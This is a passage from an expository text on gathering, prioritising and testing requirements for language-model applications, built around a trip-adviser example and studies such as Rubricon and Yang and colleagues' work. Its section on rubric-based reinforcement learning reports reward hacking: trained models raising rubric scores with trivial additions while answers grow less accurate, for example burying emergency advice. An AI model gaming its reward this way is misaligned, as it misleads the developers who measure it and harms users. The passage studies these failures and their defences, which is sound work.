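Interviews, hazard analysis and error analysis usually produce more candidate requirements than a team can use. Some repeat one another, some matter to only a few users, and some conflict. People can shorten the list by judging which requirements are important, or developers can measure which ones separate good outputs from bad ones. Either approach can remove requirements that users need.

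### A list of sixty

The trip adviser's list comes from an experiment for which Yang and colleagues needed plausible requirements for three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. They used GPT-4o to collect candidates in three ways:

- **Existing prompts.** The model extracted requirements from a published prompt for each task.
- **Anticipated failures.** The model brainstormed requirements whose omission would frustrate users, such as forgetting an important warning.
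- **Observed errors.** Three smaller models responded to 30 sample requests per task. GPT-4o criticised their outputs and turned the criticisms into requirements.

The researchers then removed near duplicates. They converted each requirement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers dropped any new requirement that scored above 0.9 against one already on the list. This left 38 candidates for travel advice, 39 for product descriptions and 40 for code explanations. They also removed candidates that were too specific, such as one about how a product improves karaoke for a certain age group.

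Three annotators then reviewed the candidates for each task. They were contacts of the researchers with relevant background knowledge. For code, all three were computer science PhD students. Each annotator saw a task description and some sample inputs, and had up to 20 minutes to mark up to ten important requirements and give reasons. The researchers kept every requirement that at least one annotator had marked, and every requirement from the existing prompts, because a developer had already approved those. Each of the three tasks ended up with 20 requirements, but the researchers don't explain how this procedure produced the same number each time.

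The final lists still contain some repetition. The travel list requires the adviser to ask users for details like their interests, and also to ask follow-up questions if users haven't stated their preferences. A lower similarity threshold might have caught this pair, but it would also have removed more requirements that sound alike but need separate tests.

### What the shares mean

Of the 60 requirements, 25 (41.7%) came from error analysis, 21 (35%) from existing prompts and 14 (23.3%) from brainstorming. The study was not designed to compare the sources, so these shares don't show which one works best.

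Requirements from existing prompts were kept automatically. Comparing the lists with the prompts shows nine of these for travel, seven for products and five for code, 21 in total. The annotators' marks determined only the choice of the other 39.

Yang and colleagues don't report how many candidates each source supplied for those 39 requirements. Suppose error analysis supplied 70 candidates and brainstorming 26. The annotators would then have kept 36% from error analysis (25 of 70) and 54% from brainstorming (14 of 26), so brainstorming would look better. If error analysis had instead supplied 26 and brainstorming 70, error analysis would look far better.

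The order in which the methods were used also matters. In both brainstorming and error analysis, GPT-4o had instructions not to repeat existing requirements, and the similarity check removed any remaining repeats. If two methods would both have found the visa requirement, it was credited only to the one used first.

The lists do show that the sources provide different kinds of requirement. Only three of the 21 requirements from existing prompts are conditional, compared with 21 of the other 39. The travel prompt specifies tone and personalisation at length, while the requirements about visas, weather and park rules all came from the other two sources. The evidence is limited to one prompt per task, but it suggests that a developer who copies requirements from other people's prompts will get few conditional ones.

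### How many people have to agree

Keeping anything that one annotator marks is a generous rule. Suppose each of three annotators marks a requirement with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it survives is

- 1 − (1 − p)³ if one mark is enough
- 3p²(1 − p) + p³ if it needs a majority
- p³ if all three must mark it

With p = 0.3, or about ten marks on a list of 33, these come to 66%, 22% and 3%. The same three people would therefore keep about 22, seven or one of the 33 requirements, depending on the rule.

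The rules differ most for requirements that matter to a minority:

| Chance that one annotator marks the requirement | One mark is enough | Majority | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| 60% | 94% | 65% | 22% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

Suppose only one annotator has travelled with two passports. That person may be the only one to mark a requirement to ask which passport the traveller will use. A majority rule would remove this requirement, but a rule that needs only one mark would keep it. Yang and colleagues chose the one-mark rule, arguing that different stakeholders naturally have different priorities.

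Keeping every requirement that at least one annotator marks preserves unusual needs, but it also preserves careless marks. The rule becomes more lenient as the panel grows. If ten annotators mark independently and each has only a 10% chance of marking a requirement, it has a 65% chance of staying. A majority rule filters out such marks and favours what most people on the panel want. Unanimity gives every annotator a veto, so with three independent annotators, even a requirement that each would mark nine times out of ten fails 27% of the time.

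Real annotators are rarely independent. People with similar backgrounds tend to choose the same things, so the three rules give more similar results. If all three annotators marked the same ten requirements, the rules would produce identical lists, and the second and third annotators would add nothing. The study doesn't report how often its annotators agreed, so it is unclear how much the choice of rule changed its lists. No rule helps people whom nobody on the panel has in mind. A travel company should probably spend more effort on choosing the panel than on deciding whether a requirement needs one mark or two.

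A team can also apply different rules to different requirements. When an omission could strand or injure someone, one person with a credible reason should be enough to keep the requirement. For tone and layout, a majority is reasonable because a mistake does little harm. The annotators' written reasons help the team tell a real need from a personal preference. For example, "My mother was refused boarding over this" is a better argument for keeping a requirement than a second mark from someone who just liked the wording.

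### Requirements that conflict

When people select requirements separately, nobody checks whether the requirements conflict. Yang and colleagues tested for conflicts by measuring how often models met each requirement with and without another requirement in the prompt. They counted a conflict if adding one requirement reduced success on the other by more than 5%. About 11.4% of pairs conflicted. A list of 20 requirements contains 190 pairs, so at that rate it would have around 22 conflicts.

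For example, making a code explanation accessible to someone with little coding knowledge conflicted with describing error handling and with describing required libraries. Success fell by as much as 41.1% in conflicts like these.

Such figures can help a developer find requirements that may conflict, but they don't prove that the requirements contradict each other. The experiment's prompts contained blocks of neighbouring requirements from a circular list, so the same requirements tended to appear together, and a drop that seems to come from two of them could have been caused by a third. The model may also have failed to meet two compatible requirements. A developer can check whether requirements are compatible by trying to write a reply that meets both. For example, "If the file is missing, the program shows a message instead of crashing" describes error handling in words that a beginner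 can follow. Since both requirements can be met, the developer should work on the prompt or the model and leave the list as it is.

Other requirements are harder to reconcile. The product list requires key information to be easy to skim, but it also bans Markdown (the simple markup for headings and bullet points) and discourages special characters. Short paragraphs might satisfy all three requirements, but a developer who wants skimmable text should check whether the ban is still needed. It may come from a website that couldn't display Markdown.

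Sometimes no reply can satisfy both requirements. Suppose the trip adviser must ask about the user's budget before recommending anything, but must also give a full itinerary in its first reply. If the user hasn't mentioned a budget, the adviser has to break one of these requirements. The developer can narrow one, so that the adviser asks first only when it knows neither the budget nor the dates, or state which takes priority. Otherwise, someone with authority over the product should decide which one to drop.

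Voting is a poor way to settle such cases. In *Requirements Prioritization*, Berander and Andrews distinguish methods that give each requirement a number from negotiation, in which stakeholders try to agree, and note that people commonly negotiate when the factors in a decision depend strongly on one another. In the itinerary example, a travel agent and a product manager could probably agree on the narrower rule in a few minutes, whereas a vote would only have shown which of two bad rules more people preferred.

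### Putting requirements in order

Even a consistent list may be too long to implement or test at once. Requirements engineers have several ways of ranking what remains, and Berander and Andrews describe the main ones. Applied to a list of 20, they look like this:

| Method | What each person does | Work for 20 requirements | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Puts each requirement in a group, such as critical, standard or optional | 20 decisions | People tend to call everything critical |
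| 100-dollar test | Divides 100 points among the requirements | An average of 5 points each | People can vote strategically |
| Pairwise comparison | Says which requirement in each pair matters more, and by how much | 190 comparisons | It is slow, and some people distrust the result |

Strategic voting can change the ranking. Suppose a manager, a travel agent and a marketer each divide 100 points among four requirements. Feasible schedules get 100 points in total, visa advice 90, safe hikes 75 and a friendly tone 35, of which 30 came from the marketer. If the marketer instead puts all 100 points on tone, it rises to 105 and moves from last place to first, while schedules and visas fall to 70 each and hikes to 55. A limit on how many points one person can give a requirement prevents this, but it can also stop people from expressing a sincere strong preference. Berander and Andrews advise against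 repeating the exercise with the same requirements, because people who have seen the first result may adjust their votes to change it.

The question people are asked when they score requirements matters as much as the scoring method. Berander and Andrews separate a requirement's importance from its penalty, which is the harm done if the system does not meet it. Users may take some requirements for granted and never praise a product for meeting them. Few people would choose a trip adviser because it mentions visas, so the visa requirement may get a low score for importance, but the penalty for omitting it is a lost holiday. If the team has already done a hazard analysis, it can use the severity scores to measure penalty.

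There is some experimental evidence on which methods are practical. In *Pair-wise comparisons versus planning game partitioning*, Karlsson, Thelin and colleagues (2007) had 15 PhD students and a professor each use both full pairwise comparison and the planning game to rank features of mobile phones. In the planning game, people sort cards into three piles and then order each pile. The participants ranked the features once by value and once by their effect on the phone's price.

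With 16 features, participants took an average of 12.0 minutes to complete the two rankings with the planning game and 26.7 minutes with pairwise comparison. Twelve of the 16 participants found the planning game easier, and only one preferred pairwise comparison. A few weeks later, the participants saw their own lists without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the planning game's list in 47% of cases and the pairwise list in 28%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

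Pairwise comparison takes much longer as lists grow. The participants needed about six seconds per pair when ranking by value. At that speed, comparing all 703 pairs of the trip adviser's 38 candidate requirements would take each person about 70 minutes. In a second experiment, Karlsson and colleagues tested software that cuts the number of comparisons to about twice the number of requirements. This version was faster than the planning game and just as easy to use, again with no significant difference in accuracy.

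"Accuracy" in these experiments means participants recognised their own opinions in the list, so a person who has never thought about transit visas will accept a ranking that puts them last. The phone features were also fairly independent of one another, unlike many requirements for a chatbot. The results are a good reason to choose a quick method, but they don't show that any of the methods identifies the requirements that matter most to users.

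The answer format can also change how many features people call essential. In *Does the Prioritization Technique Affect Stakeholders' Selection of Essential Software Product Features?*, Benestad and Hannay asked 94 people which of 16 features were essential in a new phone, and asked 44 experts which features were essential to a real software project. Some participants rated each feature as essential, significant, limited or insignificant. Others ranked the features and then said how many were essential, which left only two categories. People marked significantly more features as essential with two categories. The effect was large for the phones and larger for the real project.

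One explanation is that people tend to spread items evenly across the categories they are given. With 16 features, this would put four in each of four categories, but eight in each of two. The two-category methods also required people to choose an explicit cut-off, so the number of categories may not explain the whole difference. Either way, Benestad and Hannay warn teams not to take stakeholders' claims about what is essential at face value.

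Yang's annotators also had just two categories, marked and unmarked. The limit of ten marks kept them from calling everything important, but it also kept them from saying that a task had 15 essential requirements. A team could instead have people sort requirements into several groups, based on what could happen if a requirement isn't met. A label like "someone could be hurt or stranded" is easier to apply consistently than "high priority".

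### Selecting by measurement

Developers can also test whether a criterion favours better outputs, instead of asking people. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for rubrics. Its method generates a separate rubric for each user request, whereas the trip adviser's list has to cover every request. Each criterion has a weight of 5, 3 or 1, and a reply's score is the combined weight of the criteria it passes divided by the combined weight of all the criteria.

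Rubricon starts with sample replies to the request from a stronger and a weaker model. In the experiments, these were five replies from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model from 2024. A third model, GPT-5 mini, checks each reply against each criterion three times. The *strong-weak edge* of a criterion c is the difference between the two models' average pass rates:

e(c) = (1/|Yₛ|) Σ v̄(c, y) over y ∈ Yₛ − (1/|Y_w|) Σ v̄(c, y) over y ∈ Y_w

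Here Yₛ and Y_w are the sets of replies from the strong and weak models, and v̄(c, y) is the share of checks in which reply y passes criterion c. If the strong model passes a criterion 80% of the time and the weak model 20%, the edge is 0.6. A negative edge means the weak model passes more often, which Tkachenko and colleagues take as a sign that the criterion rewards the wrong thing.

The method then works as follows:

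1. **Generate and select.** A language model writes five draft rubrics. Rubricon keeps the one whose criteria have the highest average edge.
2. **Add.** Rubricon looks for missing criteria in four ways. *Gap fill* takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts. *Prompt coverage* breaks the user's request into separate demands and checks that the rubric covers each one. *Negative probing* and *completeness probing*, described below, test the rubric with new replies.
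3. **Prune.** Rubricon removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10. It also removes criteria that a language model considers shallow, meaning that a weak or evasive reply could pass them.

The add and prune stages can then run again on the result.

In negative probing, a model writes the weakest plausible reply that still passes every criterion. A reviewer model, which is given the request and the reply but not the rubric, lists the reply's faults. Another model call turns any faults the rubric missed into new criteria. For the trip adviser, the weak reply might be friendly, fit the user's budget and have a feasible schedule, but not mention visas. Completeness probing does the same with a reply meant to be excellent, so the reviewer looks for anything still missing.

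To evaluate the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues used four sets of tasks for which experts had already written rubrics. They covered professional work in areas such as finance and law, everyday consumer questions, and health. Eight other models, some of them newer or stronger than GPT-5.1, answered each request, and the researchers ranked the answers once with the generated rubric and once with the experts'. They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over the four sets, the first round of refinement gave these results:

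| After this step | Criteria per rubric | Agreement with expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, on average | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Selecting one draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Gap fill | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Prompt coverage | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |

A second round raised agreement to 0.428, with 32.3 criteria per rubric, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on health questions with each method's rubrics. The model scored 0.739 on physicians' criteria for 500 other questions after training with Rubricon, and 0.708 after training with the competing method.

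Choosing the draft with the highest edge improved agreement by only 0.005. Negative probing improved it by 0.026, with gains on all four sets of tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding missing criteria rather than measuring existing ones. Pruning added 0.013, but the researchers don't separate the effect of the edge from that of the model that looks for shallow criteria. In their two worked examples, nine of the 11 removals were for shallowness and two were for a negative edge.

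The averages also hide some variation. In the first round, pruning reduced agreement on the consumer questions from 0.376 to 0.354. A set of professional tasks with only 28 requests counted as much in the averages as the 1,704 health questions.

Another comparison supports keeping more requirements. When the researchers combined all five drafts, which resembles keeping every requirement that at least one annotator marks, agreement was 0.402, compared with 0.364 for the selected draft. That gain was more than half of Rubricon's total improvement. But the combined rubrics averaged 103 criteria, many of them presumably near duplicates, and removing duplicates automatically was difficult. Dropping every criterion that any check flagged as redundant also removed distinct ones, while dropping only those that all the checks flagged left duplicates in.

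A small team can use negative probing without the rest of the method. It could ask a model to write the worst reply that still meets every listed requirement, then ask a travel agent what is wrong with the reply. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics.

### Requirements that the edge undervalues

The edge measures whether a criterion helps to rank replies, and some necessary requirements don't. The following pass counts are made up, but use Rubricon's five strong and three weak replies:

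| Requirement for a trip abroad | Strong model passes | Weak model passes | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to check the entry rules | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0.80 |
| Does not recommend a deadly hiking route | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Covers the entry rules of transit countries | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Has no day with more than three hours of travel | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 | −0.60 |

The hiking requirement has an edge of zero because neither model broke it. If the adviser recommends a deadly route once in 10,000 replies, a sample of eight will almost never include that mistake. Rubricon doesn't prune a criterion just because its edge is zero, but such criteria lower a draft's average, making the draft less likely to be selected. Gap fill also skips candidates that every sample reply passes.

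The transit requirement also has an edge of zero, but because both models fail it. It may be the most useful item on the list, because it describes something even the better model gets wrong. A developer who sees only the edge can't tell this requirement from one that every model already meets.

The travel limit would be removed. The strong model might write ambitious itineraries that cross the city four times a day, while the weak one suggests a single museum. The strong model's replies may well be better overall, but travellers still couldn't keep to its schedules. Treating one model as the standard makes it hard to keep a requirement that this model breaks more often than a weaker model does.

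Chance also has a large effect with so few replies. If both models meet a criterion half the time, each reply passes or fails independently, and the checks are always correct, the edge still falls below −0.10 in about 38% of cases. Even if the strong model's true pass rate is 70% and the weak model's is 50%, the criterion has an 18% chance of being pruned. More samples would reduce this risk at a modest cost.

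The search for shallow criteria is biased against prohibitions. A reply that never mentions visas passes "Does not tell a traveller that they need no visa unless it links to an official source", so the model might flag this requirement as shallow, although a false assurance about visas can do more harm than silence. The model's instructions make an exception for necessary safety criteria, but it doesn't always apply the exception well. In one example, where a user asks what to do for a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts, Rubricon removed a criterion against delaying an ambulance by driving to the hospital instead.

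In that example, pruning raised agreement with the physicians' rubric from 0.420 to 0.925 across the eight test replies. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that future models are unlikely to make some of the mistakes that the removed criteria covered, and that no rubric can list every conceivable mistake. This is reasonable for ranking replies, since a criterion that every reply passes adds grading work without changing the order. But a company that releases a trip adviser also needs to know whether even the best of the eight replies is safe. It can use the edge to choose criteria for comparing replies, and keep serious prohibitions in a separate set of tests that every version must pass.

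## Using the list in prompts, training and monitoring

Yang and colleagues used their 60 requirements to test what happens when a team puts its whole list in the prompt. They found that models already met many of the requirements without being told, and followed the stated ones less reliably as the prompt grew.

### What models do without being told

For each of the three tasks, the researchers created 20 prompts, each with a one-line task description and ten of the 20 requirements. They arranged the requirements so that each appeared in half of the prompts. They ran each prompt on 100 requests and checked the replies against all 20 requirements, including the ten that the prompt left out. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini) date from August 2024 to January 2025.

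Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of replies that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its replies, which the researchers counted as meeting it by default. The figure depends heavily on the kind of requirement:

| Kind of requirement | Met by default |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
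| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 40.0% |
| From error analysis | 21.5% |

The figure for conditional requirements is probably too high, because the validators count inapplicable requirements as passes. A requirement that applied to only two of the 100 requests would count as met by default even if the model violated it both times.

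Developers seem to use much of their prompts to ask for things that models do anyway, since models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts by default. The low figure for error analysis is less surprising because those requirements came from other models' mistakes.

Default behaviour also changes easily when the prompt changes. When a requirement was unstated, its success rate had a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. For example, whether the trip adviser gave safety advice to solo travellers depended a lot on which other requirements were in the prompt.

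To study the effect of model updates, Yang and colleagues compared three 2024 versions of GPT-4o with one another, and did the same for three versions of Llama 3 70B. Success fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One fairly minor update to GPT-4o, from the May version to the August version, made the model 48% less likely to write skimmable product descriptions. A developer who had relied on this behaviour would have had no instruction in the prompt to remind them to check it.

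### How many instructions a model can follow

When a prompt stated only one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. At 85%, if failures were independent, only about 5% of replies would meet all 19 requirements (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

Conflicts between requirements cause some of this decline, but not all of it. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples in code explanations fell by 81.3% with no obvious conflict. Success fell similarly on two more tasks, health advice and lesson planning, from 95.0% with one requirement to 78.5% with 19.

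Newer models still have this problem, according to several 2026 studies. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on prompts with one to 12 constraints that a program could check. The strongest model's success rate fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that the performance of nearly all models dropped distinctly above 15 constraints. Most models followed constraints at the start of a list more reliably, but Claude and Gemini models did better on later ones, so no single order suits every model.

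Models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites results in which accuracy on a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, and by more than 38% when there were several constraints. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a deliberately hard test with many turns and constraints, models satisfied 37.5% of individual constraints on average, and only two Gemini models satisfied more than half. A trip adviser that mentions visas in its first reply could easily omit them from its tenth, when the user adds a second country.

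These percentages don't transfer directly to a real product, because the tests often use artificial constraints that are hard to satisfy together. Models in *ComplexIF* also did worse on format than on meaning, which seems to contradict the table above, where Yang and colleagues found that models met most format requirements by default. This is probably because the format requirements in the table, such as avoiding special characters, are things chatbots commonly do anyway, while *ComplexIF* requires precise control over form.

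### Choosing what to state

Long prompts cause trouble, and models meet many requirements without being told to, so a developer could deliberately leave some requirements out of the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested two ways to automate this, using Llama 3.3 and prompts that stated 19 requirements.

The first, COPRO-R, adapts an existing optimiser, COPRO, in which a language model proposes new wordings for a prompt and keeps those that score best. COPRO-R scores each wording by its average success rate on all the requirements, including any that the wording omits, instead of using COPRO's general judge, which rated each reply from 1 to 10.

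The second, a Bayesian optimiser, leaves the wording alone and decides which requirements to include. It treats each requirement as a switch, with 1 for stated and 0 for unstated, and looks for

r* = arg max f(r), over r ∈ {0,1}ⁿ

where f(r) is again the average success rate on all the requirements. With 20 requirements there are more than a million combinations, so the optimiser uses the results of earlier trials to choose promising ones. Both methods could try only nine prompts. These are the average success rates:

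| | Code explanation | Trip advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's prompt optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Bayesian | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

On average, COPRO-R gained 5.8 points and the Bayesian optimiser 3.8. The Bayesian optimiser also shortened the prompts by more than 40%, mostly by dropping requirements that models tend to meet anyway, including 77% of those about format.

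The gains were uneven, though, and neither method improved trip advice by even one point. COPRO-R's advantage over COPRO is also due in large part to its larger budget, since checking every requirement is expensive. When the researchers gave COPRO the same budget for code explanations, it came within 0.2% of COPRO-R but took 2.8 times as long.

The average success rate is also a poor thing to maximise for a trip adviser, because it counts a missing visa reminder no more heavily than an unwanted special character. The optimisers chose prompts using only 30 requests per task. A requirement that applies to one request in 20 would matter for only one or two of them, so dropping it would barely change the average.

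A sensible rule is to keep the full list for testing and state in the prompt only the requirements the model doesn't meet by default. The developer can find these by giving the model only the task description and testing it on requests to which each requirement applies. After adding them to the prompt, the developer can test the whole list again, because a new instruction may cause the model to neglect an old one. Requirements that protect people from serious harm should stay in the prompt even if the model currently meets them without being told, since unstated requirements are more likely to fail after an update.

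### Training on failures

A company that trains its own model can change the default behaviour instead of adding to the prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey by Chen, Han and colleagues, lists rubrics drawn from past failures as a recognised type. Three methods show how researchers have turned failures and weaker answers into training material.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *IterAlign*, developed an early method based on adversarial tests:

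1. The model being trained answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. GPT-3.5 picks out the bad replies.
3. GPT-4 writes principles that address what is wrong with them.
4. The original model revises its replies to follow the principles.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the revised replies and move on to the next batch of requests.

The principles tended to become more specific as training went on. An early one for the model Vicuna-7B was not to encourage violence, while a much later one was "Ensure accuracy in mathematical calculations." The process had little quality control, however, and one "principle" for a larger model was a comment that a message was neutral.

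Vicuna-7B's harmlessness score rose from 0.79 to 0.93 on a test in which it had to choose the better of two answers. There were only about 50 such questions, so this amounts to seven or eight more correct choices. Llama-2-7b-chat, which had already had extensive safety training, improved only from 0.90 to 0.91. The researchers did not compare their principles with a list written by people, so the experiment can't show whether deriving principles from failures is better than writing them in advance.

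*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. A language model reads the request and both answers, then writes two kinds of criteria. Hard rules come from explicit instructions in the request, such as a length limit, while principles describe less obvious qualities that make the preferred answer better. The same model then uses the criteria to judge the pair. If it doesn't pick the preferred answer, the researchers discard the criteria.

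They used the remaining data to train one model to write rubrics and another to judge answers with them. Together, the two 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70.1 on tests of judging, compared with 61.7 for the best 7-billion-parameter competitor and 57.7 for the same base model without the training. The last comparison shows that the training helped, but not how much of the benefit came from contrasting good and bad answers.

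In one example, a user asked for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two competing judges preferred an answer for its detail, even though it broke this limit. The new judge applied the limit first and chose correctly. When the researchers used their judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's average score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, rose from 77.3 to 79.5. An earlier checklist-based method had reached 78.6.

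The filter only checks whether criteria agree with the recorded preferences, and those preferences can be wrong. If people preferred a lively itinerary without a visa reminder to a dull one that included it, the filter would tend to discard criteria that favoured the reminder.

Both methods produce their criteria before or between rounds of training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, instead add criteria during training. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to each request, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. At each step, a second language model compares eight pairs of replies, each with one reply from the current model and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences the existing criteria don't cover and turns them into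 new weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to the ones people had written for that request.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared its answers with a reference model's on the AlpacaEval test:

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed rubrics written by a language model | 39.5% | 28.2% |
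| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human rubrics plus criteria found online | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The gain from 46.4% to 55.0% is large, but the right-hand column suggests that much of it came from longer answers. After adjusting for length, training on human-written rubrics gave no benefit, and the online method scored only 2.4 points higher than those rubrics.

None of these methods is a good way to discover the visa requirement. The online method's instructions forbid the language model from adding criteria from its own knowledge, so a criterion about visas can appear only if at least one reply mentions them. Experts and hazard analysis still have to supply the requirements that every version of the model overlooks.

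### When the list becomes a reward

A test suite can have gaps and still be useful, but training on a list with gaps can make the model worse. The model learns whatever raises its score, whether or not the answers improve. Rezaei and colleagues derive a limit on how far a training step can go wrong because of missing criteria:

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ C · ‖w_I‖₁

Here g_U is the step that a complete rubric would produce, and g_R is the step that the actual rubric produces. ‖w_I‖₁ is the total weight of the missing criteria, and C depends on how sensitive the model's replies are to changes in its parameters. Training can drift further from its goal when the missing criteria are more important.

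Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from mistakes by the judge. They trained a model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had three leading models check the verdicts.

The weak judge increasingly gave the trained model credit it didn't deserve. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. In 36% of all wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some of them, which is another reason to make each requirement test one thing.

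Using the stronger judge did not make up for gaps in the rubrics. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. A likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for this is correlational.

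Weights cause a separate problem because most methods add up the points for each criterion, so a model can make up for a serious omission with several trivial additions. Suppose a visa reminder is worth 5 points and eight extras, such as a packing tip and a restaurant recommendation, are worth 1 point each. A reply with the reminder and two extras scores 7 out of 13, while a reply with all eight extras and no reminder scores 8.

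*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this in medical training. A small model's score on the kind of rubric it trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians had written those criteria to check whether a reply makes the right decision for the patient. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 came more than 2,000 characters into the reply. Shortening the answers by 42% did not help.

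The incentive was visible before training began. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to mention a specific item without analysing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. A developer can run the same check in an afternoon by removing the visa reminder from some good replies and measuring how much the score falls.

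Their remedy is to group related criteria and award a group's points only if the reply meets all of them. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. One reason may be that a reply can still make up for failing one group by passing others. Grouping makes sense only for criteria that are all necessary, since otherwise a reply could lose credit for its visa reminder because it left out a packing tip.

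Choosing better weights is difficult. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can have unequal effects even when the judge is right. If meeting one criterion moves the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another moves it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first has four times as much influence. When stakeholders can't put numbers on their priorities, *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) suggests asking them to compare pairs of answers and working out which weights fit their choices. These weights still need checking against further judgements.

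Another remedy is to vary which criteria count during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly ignored 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same few every time. They measured quality with a stronger judge not used in training. Late in training on science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% on this measure with dropout and 50.4% without it.

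However, the model trained without dropout had reached 67.5% before its quality declined. Stopping at that point would have helped more than dropout did. A developer who trains on a rubric should therefore have a second judge score a sample of replies regularly, and stop when the second judge's scores start to fall, even if the training score is still rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal for when to stop training, which needs no second judge. They have the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In their experiments, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 training steps of the point where quality peaked. But this signal tracks quality as measured by the rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric is missing something.

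Other researchers try to catch the problem before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explores an AI agent that reads training logs to detect when exploitation begins. Whatever the method, the final evaluation should include criteria not used in training and some comparisons by people who haven't seen the rubric. A higher rubric score alone, like the one reported for Rubricon, can't rule out this kind of decline.

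### Keeping the list up to date

Yang and colleagues recommend running the validators for every requirement, including those not stated in the prompt, whenever the prompt or the model changes. If a new model no longer meets a requirement by default, the developer can add that requirement to the prompt.

Such comparisons need enough relevant requests. Suppose the old model includes a visa reminder in 48 of 50 replies about trips abroad, and the new one in 38. This drop of 20 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only ten requests, the same drop would be two replies, which could easily be chance. Checking many requirements also produces false alarms. If each of 20 tests has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless change, the developer should expect about one false alarm per update, and can rerun any flagged test on new requests before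 editing the prompt.

Rerunning tests can't reveal a requirement that nobody has written down, so some changes call for a new round of elicitation:

- The users change. If the company starts selling to business travellers, someone should interview them or the agents who serve them.
- The rules change. If a country replaces its visa with an online permit, the old assumptions about entry rules may be false even though every test still passes.
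- The system can do something new. An adviser that starts making bookings can cause losses that the first hazard analysis didn't consider.
- People often disagree with a validator. Yang and colleagues point out that the wording of the requirement may be ambiguous, in which case a better validator won't help.

Complaints that keep coming while every test passes are another reason to look again.

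## How expert, generated and error-based lists compare

Developers can get requirements from experts, from a language model or from the system's own mistakes. Few studies have compared these sources on the same task, and most of those that did examined criteria for judging a model's answers.

### The same tasks for experts, lay users and models

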